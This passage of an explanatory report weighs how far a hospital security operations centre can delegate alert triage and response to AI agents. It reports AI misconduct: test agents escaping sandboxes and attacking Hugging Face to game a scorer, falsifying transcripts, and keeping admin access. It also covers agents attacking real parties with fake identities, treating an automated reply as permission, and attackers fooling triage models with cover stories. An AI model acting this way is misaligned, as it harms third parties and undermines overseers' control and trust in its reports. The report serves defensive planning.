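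Few independent trials exist, and they are small. In one, researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, had 34 people sort emails and 24 look for intrusions in network traffic, with and without a language model. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports that with the model's help, participants raised fewer false alarms on the emails and missed fewer intrusions in the traffic. But they accepted the model's suggestions more readily when they were worded confidently, whether or not they were right. No participant was a professional analyst, and each judged only three emails or two traffic samples with the model's help. In the traffic task everyone worked without the model first, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

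Help Net Security's *LLMs can boost cybersecurity decisions, but not for everyone* (2025) describes a similar pattern. People using a language model did better on routine tasks such as spotting phishing, but they sometimes followed its wrong suggestions on harder ones, such as choosing defences against sophisticated attackers. This is a problem for a SOC that wants people to review the hard cases.

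### Fourteen months in a university SOC

The most detailed recent evidence from live work comes from *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026), a 14-month study by researchers at the University of South Florida. Two doctoral students worked shifts in a large university's SOC and built an agent called the Companion around the work they saw. It investigates an alert and drafts the report an analyst would otherwise write. All its tools are read-only, so it can waste time with a bad investigation but can't disable an account or close a ticket.

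In the last four months, the SOC offered the Companion to its more experienced analysts. Use was voluntary, and six analysts ran 108 tickets through it. They reused at least some of its text in 98 of their final reports (91%), but kept its verdict in only 72 (67%) and its recommended action in 74 (69%). Banstola and colleagues estimate that it cut the time its three heaviest users spent on a ticket by 30–50%.

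The analysts did catch some mistakes. One asked where a suspicious domain name had come from and found that the Companion had made it up. In another case, the Companion linked a computer to malware that the alert had mentioned only as background, and the analyst overruled it. Banstola and colleagues say that such scrutiny seems to ease the concern that analysts will trust AI too much.

Less reassuringly, 34 of the 36 verdicts that analysts changed became less serious. The published counts imply that analysts agreed all 38 times the Companion called an alert benign. All 38 may have been benign, but if any was an attack, human review missed it. Bono's trial also found that people are worst at questioning benign verdicts.

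Many of the downgrades were probably right. In 15 cases the Companion was unsure about a tunnelling service that makes a private machine reachable from the internet. The analysts knew that students at the university often run such services, and closed the alerts. But nobody independently rechecked the tickets, and a report can repeat a wrong draft word for word, so the study can't show how often the analysts or the Companion were correct.

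The time saving is also uncertain. There was no control group, and no system had recorded how long tickets took by hand, so the comparison relies on the analysts' estimates. One heavy user had estimated that a routine ticket took eight minutes by hand and a complex one 20 to 30, but took a median of 20.6 minutes with the Companion. That measured time included interruptions, so it overstates how long the work took. Analysts also chose which tickets to give the Companion, and may have picked ones they expected it to handle well.

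The study offers more evidence on what makes analysts willing to use an agent. They hardly used the Companion in the first four weeks. Then the researchers had it attach screenshots of the pages behind each lookup, and by the final four weeks it handled 48% of the SOC's tickets. A screenshot lets an analyst confirm in seconds that a record is genuine, but it doesn't show that the record is relevant. In the malware case, the Companion had looked up a real file that had nothing to do with the computer.

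### How many attacks does review catch?

Let *m* be the share of attacks that a model wrongly dismisses and *k* the share of those misses that a reviewer catches. The share of attacks still missed is

$$m(1-k)$$

Suppose that the model misses 10% of attacks.

| What the reviewer does | Share of the model's misses caught | Attacks still missed |
|---|---|---|
| Rechecks every dismissal independently | 70% | 3% |
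| Rechecks every dismissal, but the same evidence misleads her | 20% | 8% |
| Sees only the alerts that the model escalates | 0% | 10% |

When a person rechecks every alert the agent dismisses, the number of attacks that go undetected can depend on whether the reviewer sees the agent's verdict. In Bono's trial, analysts caught 83% of the planted misses when they worked without the verdict and 54% when they saw it. If the agent missed 10% of attacks, these rates would leave 1.7% and 4.6% of attacks undetected. An auditor who asked only whether a person reviews every dismissal would rate both reviews the same, since both cover the same number of alerts.

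The 10% in the last row is correct only if the reviewer never dismisses a real attack that the model escalated. In Bono's trial, analysts wrongly rejected 12% of the agent's correct "malicious" verdicts. At that rate, the share of attacks missed would rise from 10% to about 21%.

Bono nevertheless recommends reviewing only escalations, and Microsoft's product already works this way. He argues that analysts mostly agree with the agent's dismissals, so there is little benefit in showing them. His own figures suggest a larger benefit. For an agent that catches 80% of attacks, which he says is close to Microsoft's internal measurements, analysts who see only its "malicious" verdicts end up catching

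$$0.80 \times 0.88 \approx 70\%$$

of all attacks. If they also read the dismissals and catch 54% of the agent's misses, the total is

$$0.80 \times 0.88 + 0.20 \times 0.54 \approx 81\%$$

Analysts working without the agent caught 79%. Bono reports that the difference between 70% and 79% isn't statistically significant, but in a trial of this size that is weak evidence that using the agent didn't make analysts catch less.

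### What review costs

The argument for skipping the emails the agent dismisses is that doing so saves the most time. In the trial, analysts found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute with the agent, and 83% of that gain came from not reading those emails. When analysts read the whole queue, the agent saved only 11% of their time, which could easily be due to chance.

Suppose the hospital's agent dismisses 1,900 of its 2,000 daily alerts. Without the agent, analysts would need 167 hours to read all 2,000 at five minutes each. They would need just as long with the agent if they rechecked every dismissal as thoroughly and also read the 100 escalations. If the South Florida estimate held here, a well-designed report might cut this time by 30–50%, but that would still leave at least 83 hours of work a day.

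Human review before every action slows the response. If the agent waits half an hour for permission to disable the contractor's account, an average criminal intruder will already have reached another machine. An analyst can approve requests within seconds, but then she is mostly trusting the agent's summary. Official guidance calls for human approval of only the most serious actions.

As a compromise, the hospital could recheck a random 5% of the dismissals, which is 95 alerts a day, or about one analyst's shift. With so few to read, the analyst can judge each alert before seeing the agent's verdict, which makes her more like the reviewer who catches 70% of misses than the one who catches 20%.

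Random sampling does little to catch missed attacks, though. It catches 5% × 70% = 3.5% of the agent's misses, so the share of attacks missed falls from 10% to 9.65%. It is also a very slow way to discover that the agent is failing. If one alert in 10,000 comes from an attack, as at the large SOC that Ndichu and colleagues cite, the hospital gets an attack alert about every five days and the agent misses one about every 50 days. The sample would reveal a miss roughly once in four years.

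The hospital can do better by choosing which dismissals to recheck. It might choose those involving the scan server, or those where the agent's searches found no records, since the agents that Tsegai and colleagues tested often dismissed attacks because a search found nothing. If the chosen 5% of dismissals contained half of the agent's misses, a reviewer who caught 70% of those would cut the share of attacks missed to 6.5%. An intruder who learned the selection rule could try to avoid being selected, so some of the sample should remain random.

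Planted attacks like those Kersten and colleagues used would reveal the miss rate much sooner, provided they resemble real attacks. Some should go to the reviewer with a false "harmless" verdict attached, so that the hospital learns whether the reviewer notices the agent's errors as well as how often the agent makes them.

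## Can the defending system itself cause the harm?

Human review can catch some of the attacks an agent misses. But an agent that can disable accounts and disconnect machines can also damage the network it is supposed to defend.

Such an agent is unusually risky because it has access to most of the network, reads text that attackers have written, and can act faster than anyone can intervene. Other defenders usually have only some of these features. An analyst has wide access and reads the same emails and logs, but works slowly enough for a colleague to notice a mistake. A scripted playbook is as fast as an agent, but doesn't treat the wording of an email as an instruction.

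If an agent takes *r* harmful actions a minute, and the SOC needs *d* minutes to notice and *s* minutes to stop it, the number of harmful actions is

$$r(d+s)$$

An agent that wrongly disables ten accounts a minute will disable 250 if the SOC notices after 20 minutes and stops it five minutes later. An instant off switch would prevent only the last 50 of those lockouts.

An agent can cause harm in three ways. An attacker can take control of it, it can make a mistake, or it can overreach by pursuing its task beyond what its operators permitted. A defence against one of these may not prevent the others. Training an agent to ignore injected text, for example, won't stop it from disconnecting the wrong server.

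### Capture and honest error

An attacker who hijacks an agent, through prompt injection or a backdoor, can use whatever access the agent has. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a test of ChatGPT Agent, a general-purpose agent that can use websites on a person's behalf. Experts from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two ordinary software flaws in it. They first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but when they combined the flaws with a hijacking of the agent, the attack worked about half the time. It would have let an attacker control the systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on any website where the user had logged in.

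The 50% figure comes from a skilled team attacking one product in 2025, so it doesn't measure how easily a criminal could capture a hospital's agent today. But people who had checked the software and the model separately might have judged both safe. The hospital's agent would be a more valuable target, because it can reach much more than one person's accounts.

An honest error, in which the agent follows its instructions but gets the facts wrong, can cause harm without an attacker. For example, the agent might decide that the contractor's 02:40 login is an attack and disconnect the scan server, or it might disconnect the wrong one of two servers with similar names. AIDA, the triage system that Tsegai and colleagues built, wrongly escalated about 1.2% of harmless alerts. At that rate, a hospital with 2,000 alerts a day would have more than 20 false disconnections a day if it disconnected a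 machine for every escalated alert. Conventional software can do the same kind of damage, as the CrowdStrike update did.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented case of overreach happened in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity to measure what the models could do. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and didn't intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use, also took part.

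The agents were supposed to be cut off from the internet and from each other, but they bypassed both restrictions. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of the production workers that handle Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator control of a cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They also modified a private repository, but the change never reached a released product.

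Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who work for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. They were unpaid, though OpenAI could remove confidential information from what they published. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they report that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

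Only a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched found the board. But of the 533 active on it during the main phase of the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. Wijk and colleagues conclude that these agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, but joined because it would help the group cheat on the test. This conclusion relies partly on the agents' written reasoning, which is not always an accurate account of why a model acted.

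Impossible tasks seem to have been an important cause. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. Its report emphasises that the agents were looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. On either account, the agents attacked another company to get a better score, without being asked to.

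OpenAI's earlier training had also rewarded similar behaviour. In one exercise, an agent received a positive reward after copying the reference answer from a place it wasn't supposed to reach. OpenAI's later review found that unauthorised probing of this kind became more common during a training run that helped produce the research model.

### Why nobody stopped it sooner

People at OpenAI could have stopped the tests at any time, and they had several warnings. In late May an internal team saw that an agent was using an earlier message board and that there had been cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents, but the on-call staff let the test continue. On 5 July staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. The staff took the service offline and restarted cyber testing two days later, and the attack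 on Hugging Face followed within a week.

OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the attack only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed it. In the formula above, *d* was at least a week. The staff who saw the early warnings misjudged how serious the behaviour was, much as Target's team apparently did in 2013.

Stopping an agent also doesn't undo what it has already done. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. The next day, OpenAI's staff had to remove 22 administrator accounts that models had created. A hospital that switched off a misbehaving agent would have to look for new accounts, changed settings and copied passwords.

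The records can be unreliable too. Wijk and colleagues found small-scale falsification by agents in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, but OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Both agree that the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than human investigators. A hospital investigating its own agent would still need records that the agent couldn't have altered, which is hard to arrange when the agent's job gives it access to the logs.

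### How AI helped Hugging Face

The incident is also some evidence for defensive AI. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the discovery of the intrusion to a system that uses language models to triage security data. The company then ran AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct the timeline, list the passwords and keys the attackers had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. It estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days.

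No outsider has checked that estimate, and the disclosure doesn't say how accurate the reconstruction was. The detection system also didn't prevent the theft of credentials or the spread of the attack over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests this didn't always happen before.

Reconstructing an attack is a much safer job for an agent than responding to one. The agent needs permission only to read logs, not to change anything, and analysts can check its account against the records. It could still follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in the logs, but it would then produce a misleading report rather than disconnect a server.

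Hugging Face first tried commercial models for this work, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The filters couldn't distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run on their own machines. Hugging Face recommends that other defenders test such a model and have it ready before they need it.

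### The UK institute's tests

In the same month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found overreach in its own research. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge, using seven models, in which agents were meant to attack a simulated network. In 10 of those runs, the agents instead acted against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions.

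| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The runs weren't independent, so the counts in the table can't support a precise rate for either model, even though Mythos 5 looks much worse than Sol. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left online.

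In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases the outcome depended on someone's vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled the developers' cyber filters. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules, but other agents overreached even with correct instructions. OpenAI adds that the prompt stated which networks were in scope but didn't explain how the agents could use the open internet. AISI can't yet say when the agents understood they were acting in the real world. If an agent believed the people it was deceiving were part of the exercise, its behaviour was partly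 an honest error.

The activity continued from 25 July until 28 July, when a general security monitor flagged unusual traffic. AISI then ended every run within an hour, so here too the problem took far longer to notice than to stop.

In September, AISI published a test of GPT-6 Astra run entirely in simulation. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed attacks on simulated software suppliers outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5. AISI had again switched off the cyber filters. Astra still occasionally completed such an attack when AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

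Astra often asked for permission first, and the other two models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated that as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A tired analyst who sends a vague answer could create the same problem.

In AISI's view, the main limitation is that Astra may have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation. In contrast to AISI's results, OpenAI's own tests in realistic browsing and workplace settings found Astra significantly less likely than Sol to lose data, gain excessive access or get round controls. Both findings could be correct, because a model might behave better than its predecessor at office work and worse when its task is to break into something. A SOC's agent falls between these cases because it works in an ordinary workplace but has to reason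 about attacks.

### How much of this applies to a SOC?

These tests show that agents can overreach, but a hospital can't use them to estimate how often its own agent would do so. METR has counted 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped a test environment or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That count covers only known cases, and it can't be converted into a rate because nobody knows how many runs were uneventful.

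Most defensive work should be less likely than these tests to produce overreach. Agents in the tests had already been told to attack something, so they only had to extend the attack to a new target. Many had impossible tasks, and some had far more computing time than customers' agents get. OpenAI reports that restoring the standard instructions and surrounding software from its public products can make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in the runs where it was tried. These are preliminary results from a company assessing its own safeguards, and they concern a failure it had just studied closely.

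Some of the conditions could easily occur in a SOC, though. Investigations can also be impossible, because logs are often missing. Suppose the hospital's agent has to find out how the intruder got the contractor's password, and the only useful records are on the contractor's server. If the agent finds a working password for that server in an old email, it might log in and look. The hospital would then have broken into another company's computer because its agent did what the task required.

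A SOC may also have fewer safeguards than an ordinary customer. Hugging Face's experience gives defenders a reason to use models that don't refuse to handle attack data. But a SOC that runs an open-weight model on its own machines also loses the provider's monitoring and has to replace it.

A hospital also cannot assume that an agent could reach only the systems it has permission to use. In December 2026 AISI reported a test on a hardened simulated company network (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra started with network access but no login for the company's Windows systems, and they gained administrative control of the research systems in every run they completed. No security team was responding, the models' safeguards were off, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had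 intended. But a defensive agent starts with valid logins, and the hospital's SOC may be less suspicious of its activity than of an outsider's.

Even rare overreach would matter at the volume of alerts a security operations centre handles. If an agent overreached in one investigation in 100,000, a hospital where it investigated 2,000 alerts a day would have a case about every 50 days.

### When many organisations share one system

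A fault in a widely used model or product can harm all its customers at once. Suppose ten hospitals in a region each use an agent that has a 1-in-1,000 chance each day of wrongly disconnecting the scan server. If the faults are unrelated, patients can almost always go to another hospital. If all ten agents fail for the same reason, every hospital loses its scan server on the same day, about once every three years. The average number of outages is the same in both cases, but the shared fault does much more harm because patients have no other hospital in the region to go to.

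More generally, let *c* be the daily chance of a fault that affects everyone, and *i* the chance that any one hospital's agent fails for its own reasons. The chance that all *n* hospitals fail together is

$$c + (1-c)\,i^n$$

With ten hospitals, the second term is practically zero, so nearly all of the risk comes from *c*. A hospital can reduce *i* by setting up its own agent carefully, but that barely reduces the risk of a regional failure.

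The Hugging Face attack is the closest thing to a real example with agents, and in that case separating copies of a model wasn't enough to stop them from failing together. OpenAI had put its agents in separate environments, but they ran on just two models and all depended on one service for software packages, which they used to communicate with each other and reach the internet. The agents also influenced each other through the message board, which agents at separate hospitals normally couldn't do, so the 90% that joined in can't be used as an estimate of *c*.

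Customers can also lose a shared system when nothing is wrong with their own copy. The filters that blocked Hugging Face's analysis would presumably have blocked any other customer who sent similar material, even during a widespread attack. A supplier may have to withdraw a model. OpenAI shut down its internal research model and the models derived from it on 25 July. If it had to shut down a model that SOCs rely on, those SOCs would all lose their agents on the same day.

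Sharing a system still has advantages. A supplier that sees an attack on one customer can protect the rest within hours, and it can fix a fault once for everyone. Using several products costs more, and each adds its own flaws. It may not even prevent a shared failure, because products from different suppliers can run on the same language model. A hospital would have to ask each supplier which model it uses.

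Keeping a spare model from another developer, as Hugging Face recommends for other reasons, would protect a hospital against losing its main model. But the spare might perform much worse, like one of the models Tsegai and colleagues tried in AIDA.

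## Which decisions can be delegated, and under what limits?

Even with backup models, a hospital has to decide which actions a model may take without human approval. Evidence that justifies isolating an office laptop wouldn't justify shutting down a power plant, because a mistaken shutdown would do much more harm.

### How strong must an alarm be?

Let *p* be the probability that an alarm comes from a real attack, *C* the cost of acting if the alarm is false, and *L* the loss that acting now avoids if the attack is real. On average, acting costs (1 − *p*)*C* in needless disruption, and holding back costs *pL* in avoidable damage. Acting is the better choice when *pL* is larger than (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as

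$$p > \frac{C}{C+L}$$

Suppose isolating a laptop by mistake costs $500 in lost work, while isolating it in time prevents $50,000 of damage by an intruder. The threshold for acting is a 500 ÷ 50,500, or about 1%, chance that the alarm is real. If the chance is 3%, the hospital should isolate the laptop even though the alarm is probably false. Shutting down a plant by mistake might cost $5 million, while shutting it down in time might prevent a $10 million loss. The threshold is 5 ÷ 15, or about 33%.

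A low threshold can cause a lot of disruption. If a detector raises 1,000 false alarms and about ten true ones a day, *p* is about 1% for a typical alarm. Isolating a laptop every time would cost about $500,000 a day and avoid about the same amount in damage. In practice the hospital would lose money, because the cost per laptop rises as more are isolated. Isolating one laptop inconveniences one person, but isolating a thousand would swamp the help desk and leave wards without computers. The hospital therefore needs a cap on how many machines the software may isolate at once, as well as a threshold for each one.

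The rule also helps determine when opacity matters. If the hospital knows only that *p* is between 5% and 60%, it should still isolate the laptop, because that is the right choice anywhere in the range. Whether to shut down the plant depends on where *p* lies in that range, so the plant's owner needs a much better estimate.

A model's stated confidence is a poor substitute for such an estimate. Canale checked this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the actual outcome. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The confidence stated by two of Google's Gemini models scored 0.25 and 0.18, and some small models that Canale trained stated 90% for every alert. A SOC can instead count how many past alarms with a similar score were real, although that figure will go out of date as attacks change.

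### When an attacker wants the response

The calculation so far covers only accidental false alarms, but an attacker may also set them off on purpose. The attacker gains more by doing this when the automatic response is more disruptive. This problem is older than machine learning. If a playbook disables any account with 20 failed logins in a minute, anyone who knows the doctors' usernames can lock them all out by typing wrong passwords.

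Deliberate false alarms also lower *p*. Suppose the plant has ten alarms that look equally serious, of which four are real attempts to take over the controls and six are accidents. With *p* at 40%, an automatic shutdown is justified. Then an extortionist learns about the shutdown rule and fakes five more alarms, which takes only enough skill to imitate a takeover. Now only four of the 15 alarms are real attempts, so *p* falls to 27% and the shutdown is no longer justified.

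The plant's owner could require evidence that is harder to fake, such as matching readings from sensors on a separate network. The owner could also choose a less disruptive response that an attacker gains little by provoking, such as cutting remote connections while the plant keeps running.

### Can someone undo it in time?

Making an action easy to reverse lowers *C*. If the laptop's isolation ends after 30 minutes unless an analyst extends it, a false alarm might cost $50 instead of $500, and the threshold falls from 1% to 0.1%. But an analyst has to look at the case within those 30 minutes, or a real intruder will regain access to the laptop.

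An action is reversible in practice only if someone can undo it and notices the mistake before it does lasting harm. The hospital can reconnect its scan server in a minute, but that doesn't help a stroke patient who needed a scan while it was off. Closing an alert is one of the hardest actions to reverse in practice. An analyst can reopen the alert with one click, but if the agent closed it wrongly, she probably has no reason to look at it again.

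The cost rule also applies to closing alerts, with *C* as the cost of a wasted check. If five minutes of an analyst's time cost $5 and a missed intruder does $1 million of damage, an alert is worth checking if the chance that it came from an attack is above 1 in 200,000. AIDA, the triage system that Tsegai and colleagues built, might meet that standard. If one alert in 10,000 came from an attack and AIDA's measured error rates held, about one in 320,000 of the alerts it closed would be from an attack. But those error rates come mostly from noisy scans of a web server, and the share would be much higher if an intruder had learned how to get his alerts closed.

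### A language model behind a fixed policy

Canale tested how many attacks a defender misses by letting a language model close alerts, first with few limits and then with stricter ones. He is the study's only author, and the design he tested comes from his own earlier essay. He simulated a company with 200 people, 343 devices and about 415,000 logged events a day, based on published descriptions of Google's infrastructure. He attacked it in 26 ways and added harmless activity that looked similar, such as nightly backups and emergency repairs.

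Conventional detectors picked out suspicious events, and another program combined weak signals about the same person, device or service into a risk score. A language model then read the resulting alerts and could close any that it rated harmless with at least 70% confidence. In a two-day run, the earlier stages detected 39 of 73 attacks and raised about 33 false alarms a day. Gemini 4 cut the false alarms to about three a day but closed every alert for 12 of the 39 detected attacks (31%). A smaller Gemini model closed every alert for 17 of them (44%).

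That is too many under the cost rule. If a model closed 90% of harmless alerts and 40% of attack alerts, and one alert in 10,000 came from an attack, about one in 22,500 closed alerts would be an attack. The expected loss from closing an alert would be about $44, while checking it would cost $5.

The models were too willing to accept innocent explanations, though no answer cited an event missing from the records. Canale had another model play an intruder who could write in certain fields, such as the command that starts a program, and could try again after each verdict. Crude instructions to classify the activity as benign almost never worked, but cover stories did, such as a note that the engineering team had authorised a debugging tool for an urgent repair. Within eight attempts, the intruder got the smaller Gemini model to dismiss 56% of the attacks it hadn't already dismissed. The figure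 for Gemini 4 was 17% within four attempts.

Canale then limited what the model could decide. Rare, severe signals and all alerts with a risk score of 0.9 or more went straight to analysts. The model could close the rest only if its stated confidence was at least 90%. Canale also improved the earlier stages by tuning the detection rules and letting risk spread between linked people, devices and services.

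| Over three two-day runs | Attacks caught | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|
| Improved detection, no language model | 127 of 209 (61%) | 17.8 |
| Improved detection, Gemini 4 and fixed policy | 127 of 209 (61%) | 5.8 |

Of the 127 attacks, 102 would have reached analysts whatever Gemini 4 decided. The other 25 depended on its decisions, and all of them reached analysts too. The model closed 109 alerts that contained traces of attacks, but each attack had set off several alerts, and at least one stayed open. If an attack had set off only one alert, a single wrong decision could have hidden it from analysts.

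Zero losses in 25 is also consistent with a true loss rate of up to about 11%. In three more runs that Canale generated after fixing the design, the pipeline caught 57% of attacks and the model erased four.

The improved detection helped more than the policy did. In one run, Gemini 4 kept 37% of attacks with the simpler detection and 67% with the improved version, and the number of false alarms was the same. Over the three original runs, the policy's limits on closing alerts kept about four more attacks and added 2.5 false alarms a day. Applying the policy before the model instead of after it changed no decisions, because the model couldn't close the high-risk alerts either way, but it reduced calls to the model by 19%.

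The pipeline caught 88% of attacks of the types Canale had in mind when he tuned its rules, but only 14 of 81 attacks (17%) of types he wrote afterwards. The conventional rules were the main cause of the drop, so a better language model wouldn't fix it.

Real logs gave poor results too. In 58 days of login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which include a team's staged attacks, Canale's pipelines found the team only once, even when he allowed 100 false alarms a day. In records from a US defence research programme, they detected all three labelled attacks within minutes but raised 109 false alarms a day. These tests were harder than the conditions the pipelines were designed for, because neither collection had the many linked sources they need. The simulation is easier than real use, because it logs everything and never loses track of which device belongs to whom. In a hospital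 with patchy records, the pipelines might do little better than they did on the real logs.

Canale also let software contain attacks based on the model's verdicts. The software contained 17 attacks, in a median of 8.9 minutes, and two of its 16 actions a day were against harmless activity. When a person reviewed every alert, the defenders contained 32 attacks, but in a median of 28.7 minutes and with 76 reviews a day instead of six.

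If the other 14 hit real attacks, *p* was about 88%, far above the threshold for a laptop or a plant. But the simulated company suffered between 35 and 49 attacks a day. If attacks were a thousand times rarer, or about one every three or four weeks, and the software still made two mistakes a day, only about 0.7% of its actions would hit a real attack. That isn't enough to justify isolating even a laptop.

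### A threshold hidden in training

A supplier can build a cost threshold into a model without the SOC's knowledge. Canale trained a small model by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The main part of the reward was:

| | Alert is harmless | Alert is an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Model closes it | +1 | −1 |
| Model sends it for review | 0 | +0.5 |

If an alert has a probability *p* of being an attack, the average reward is (1 − *p*) − *p* for closing it and 0.5*p* for sending it for review. Closing it therefore gives the higher reward whenever *p* is below 40%. A model trained on these rewards would learn to close alerts with a one-in-three chance of being an attack, even if the hospital using it would want to check an alert with a 1-in-200,000 chance.

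All six reward-based training runs that Canale tested on unfamiliar attack types made the model worse at handling them. It wrongly closed 43–86% of those attack alerts, up from 36% before those runs. He thinks the reward may be the reason but couldn't confirm it, and making the penalty for closing an attack five times larger gave mixed results. A second round of ordinary training on labelled examples cut the figure to 13%. A SOC that buys a trained agent should ask its supplier how heavily training penalised a missed attack compared with a needless review.

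### What governments advise

The Australian Signals Directorate's 2026 guidance for defenders recommends limiting autonomous actions to those that are narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible. It also advises keeping human approval for actions that change a system's state. Read literally, the two rules conflict over actions such as disabling an account, which changes the system's state but is reversible. They are compatible if a person can approve a type of action in advance, such as isolating any single laptop that starts encrypting files. The agency also suggests using AI to run several response playbooks at once when incidents pile up, which would hardly be possible if a person had to approve every step.

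*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with five agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, is stricter and advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Very little of a SOC's work qualifies, since security logs can reveal who works where and which machines are vulnerable. A hospital that strictly followed this advice would keep agents out of its SOC, but the Australian guidance for defenders describes many ways to use them there.

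The joint advice is more useful on how to set limits. The agencies want system designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need approval, and to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. They describe an agent that installs security patches and has broad permission to change files. An insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and it does both because its permissions allow it. The agencies recommend requiring human approval for any request to delete logs, and preventing agents from changing their own permissions. The technology news site DIGIT reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also warns against relying on an agent's written instructions alone.

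The agencies want agents that are uncertain to stop and refer the case to a person. This recommendation suits cyber defence less well than invoice approval, where stopping is nearly always safe. A defensive agent that stops may leave an intruder free to carry on, and intruders can create uncertainty on purpose. The hospital therefore has to choose in advance what happens while the agent waits. It might keep the laptop isolated but leave the scan server connected, because wrongly isolating the laptop would do less harm than leaving an intruder on it, while the reverse is true of the server.

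In September 2026 Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, proposed rating the risk of automating a defensive action by the action's reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports the proposal, which appeared in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*. Chismon argues that attackers get a clear signal of success, because an exploit either works or doesn't, while defenders often can't tell whether an action helped. Defenders also work on live systems, where a patch might take down the connection that staff use from home. He adds that, to some board members, a botched defence that stopped the company's computers would look much like an attack.

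Predictability deserves more attention than it gets in most guidance, because defenders often don't know *C*. Blocking a network route does no harm if nothing uses it, but the hospital may not know that a laboratory machine uses it once a month. Chismon wants research into proving that supposedly low-risk actions are low-risk, according to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. For example, AI might analyse traffic logs to show that an organisation knows every route its users connect by, or take a program apart to find every network connection it could make. Defenders would rely more on the proof than on the model's output, so the model could stay opaque. For now, the system's lowest-risk action is often just to advise a person.

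Applied to the hospital, these criteria suggest limits like the following:

| Action | Harm if it is wrong | Can the hospital undo it in time? | Suitable limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise an alert for an analyst | She may be misled | Yes, if she checks the records | Agent may do it alone |
| Isolate one office laptop for 30 minutes | One person can't work | Yes | Agent may do it alone, up to a fixed number of laptops |
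| Suspend the contractor's account overnight | Repairs may wait | Usually, if the contractor can reach someone | Preapproved, with a call to the on-call engineer |
| Close an alert | An intruder may stay for months | Rarely, because nobody looks again | Only alerts that a fixed policy allows |
| Disconnect the scan server | Patients may go without scans | Not for a patient who needed one | A person decides |
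| Delete logs or restore old data | The hospital loses evidence or records | Often not | A person decides, and a second person confirms |

The hospital has to enforce these limits in ordinary software outside the model, or an injected instruction could remove them. Attackers can also exploit the limits. If the agent may isolate only five laptops at once, an intruder could set off alarms on five and then use a sixth, so reaching the cap should alert a person immediately. Agents sometimes get round restrictions too, so the accounts an agent uses shouldn't have permission to take any of the actions in the lower rows.

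### Does waiting for approval lose?

The NCSC is also planning far more automation than it thinks organisations can rely on today. Its Cyber Shield programme would use agents to find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. The agency justifies the programme by saying that it expects attackers to "move at machine speed". "Red" agents would look for weaknesses, and "blue" agents would defend against threats in real time. Anne Keast-Butler, who directs the NCSC's parent intelligence agency, GCHQ, wants the system operational within five years, according to Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure*.

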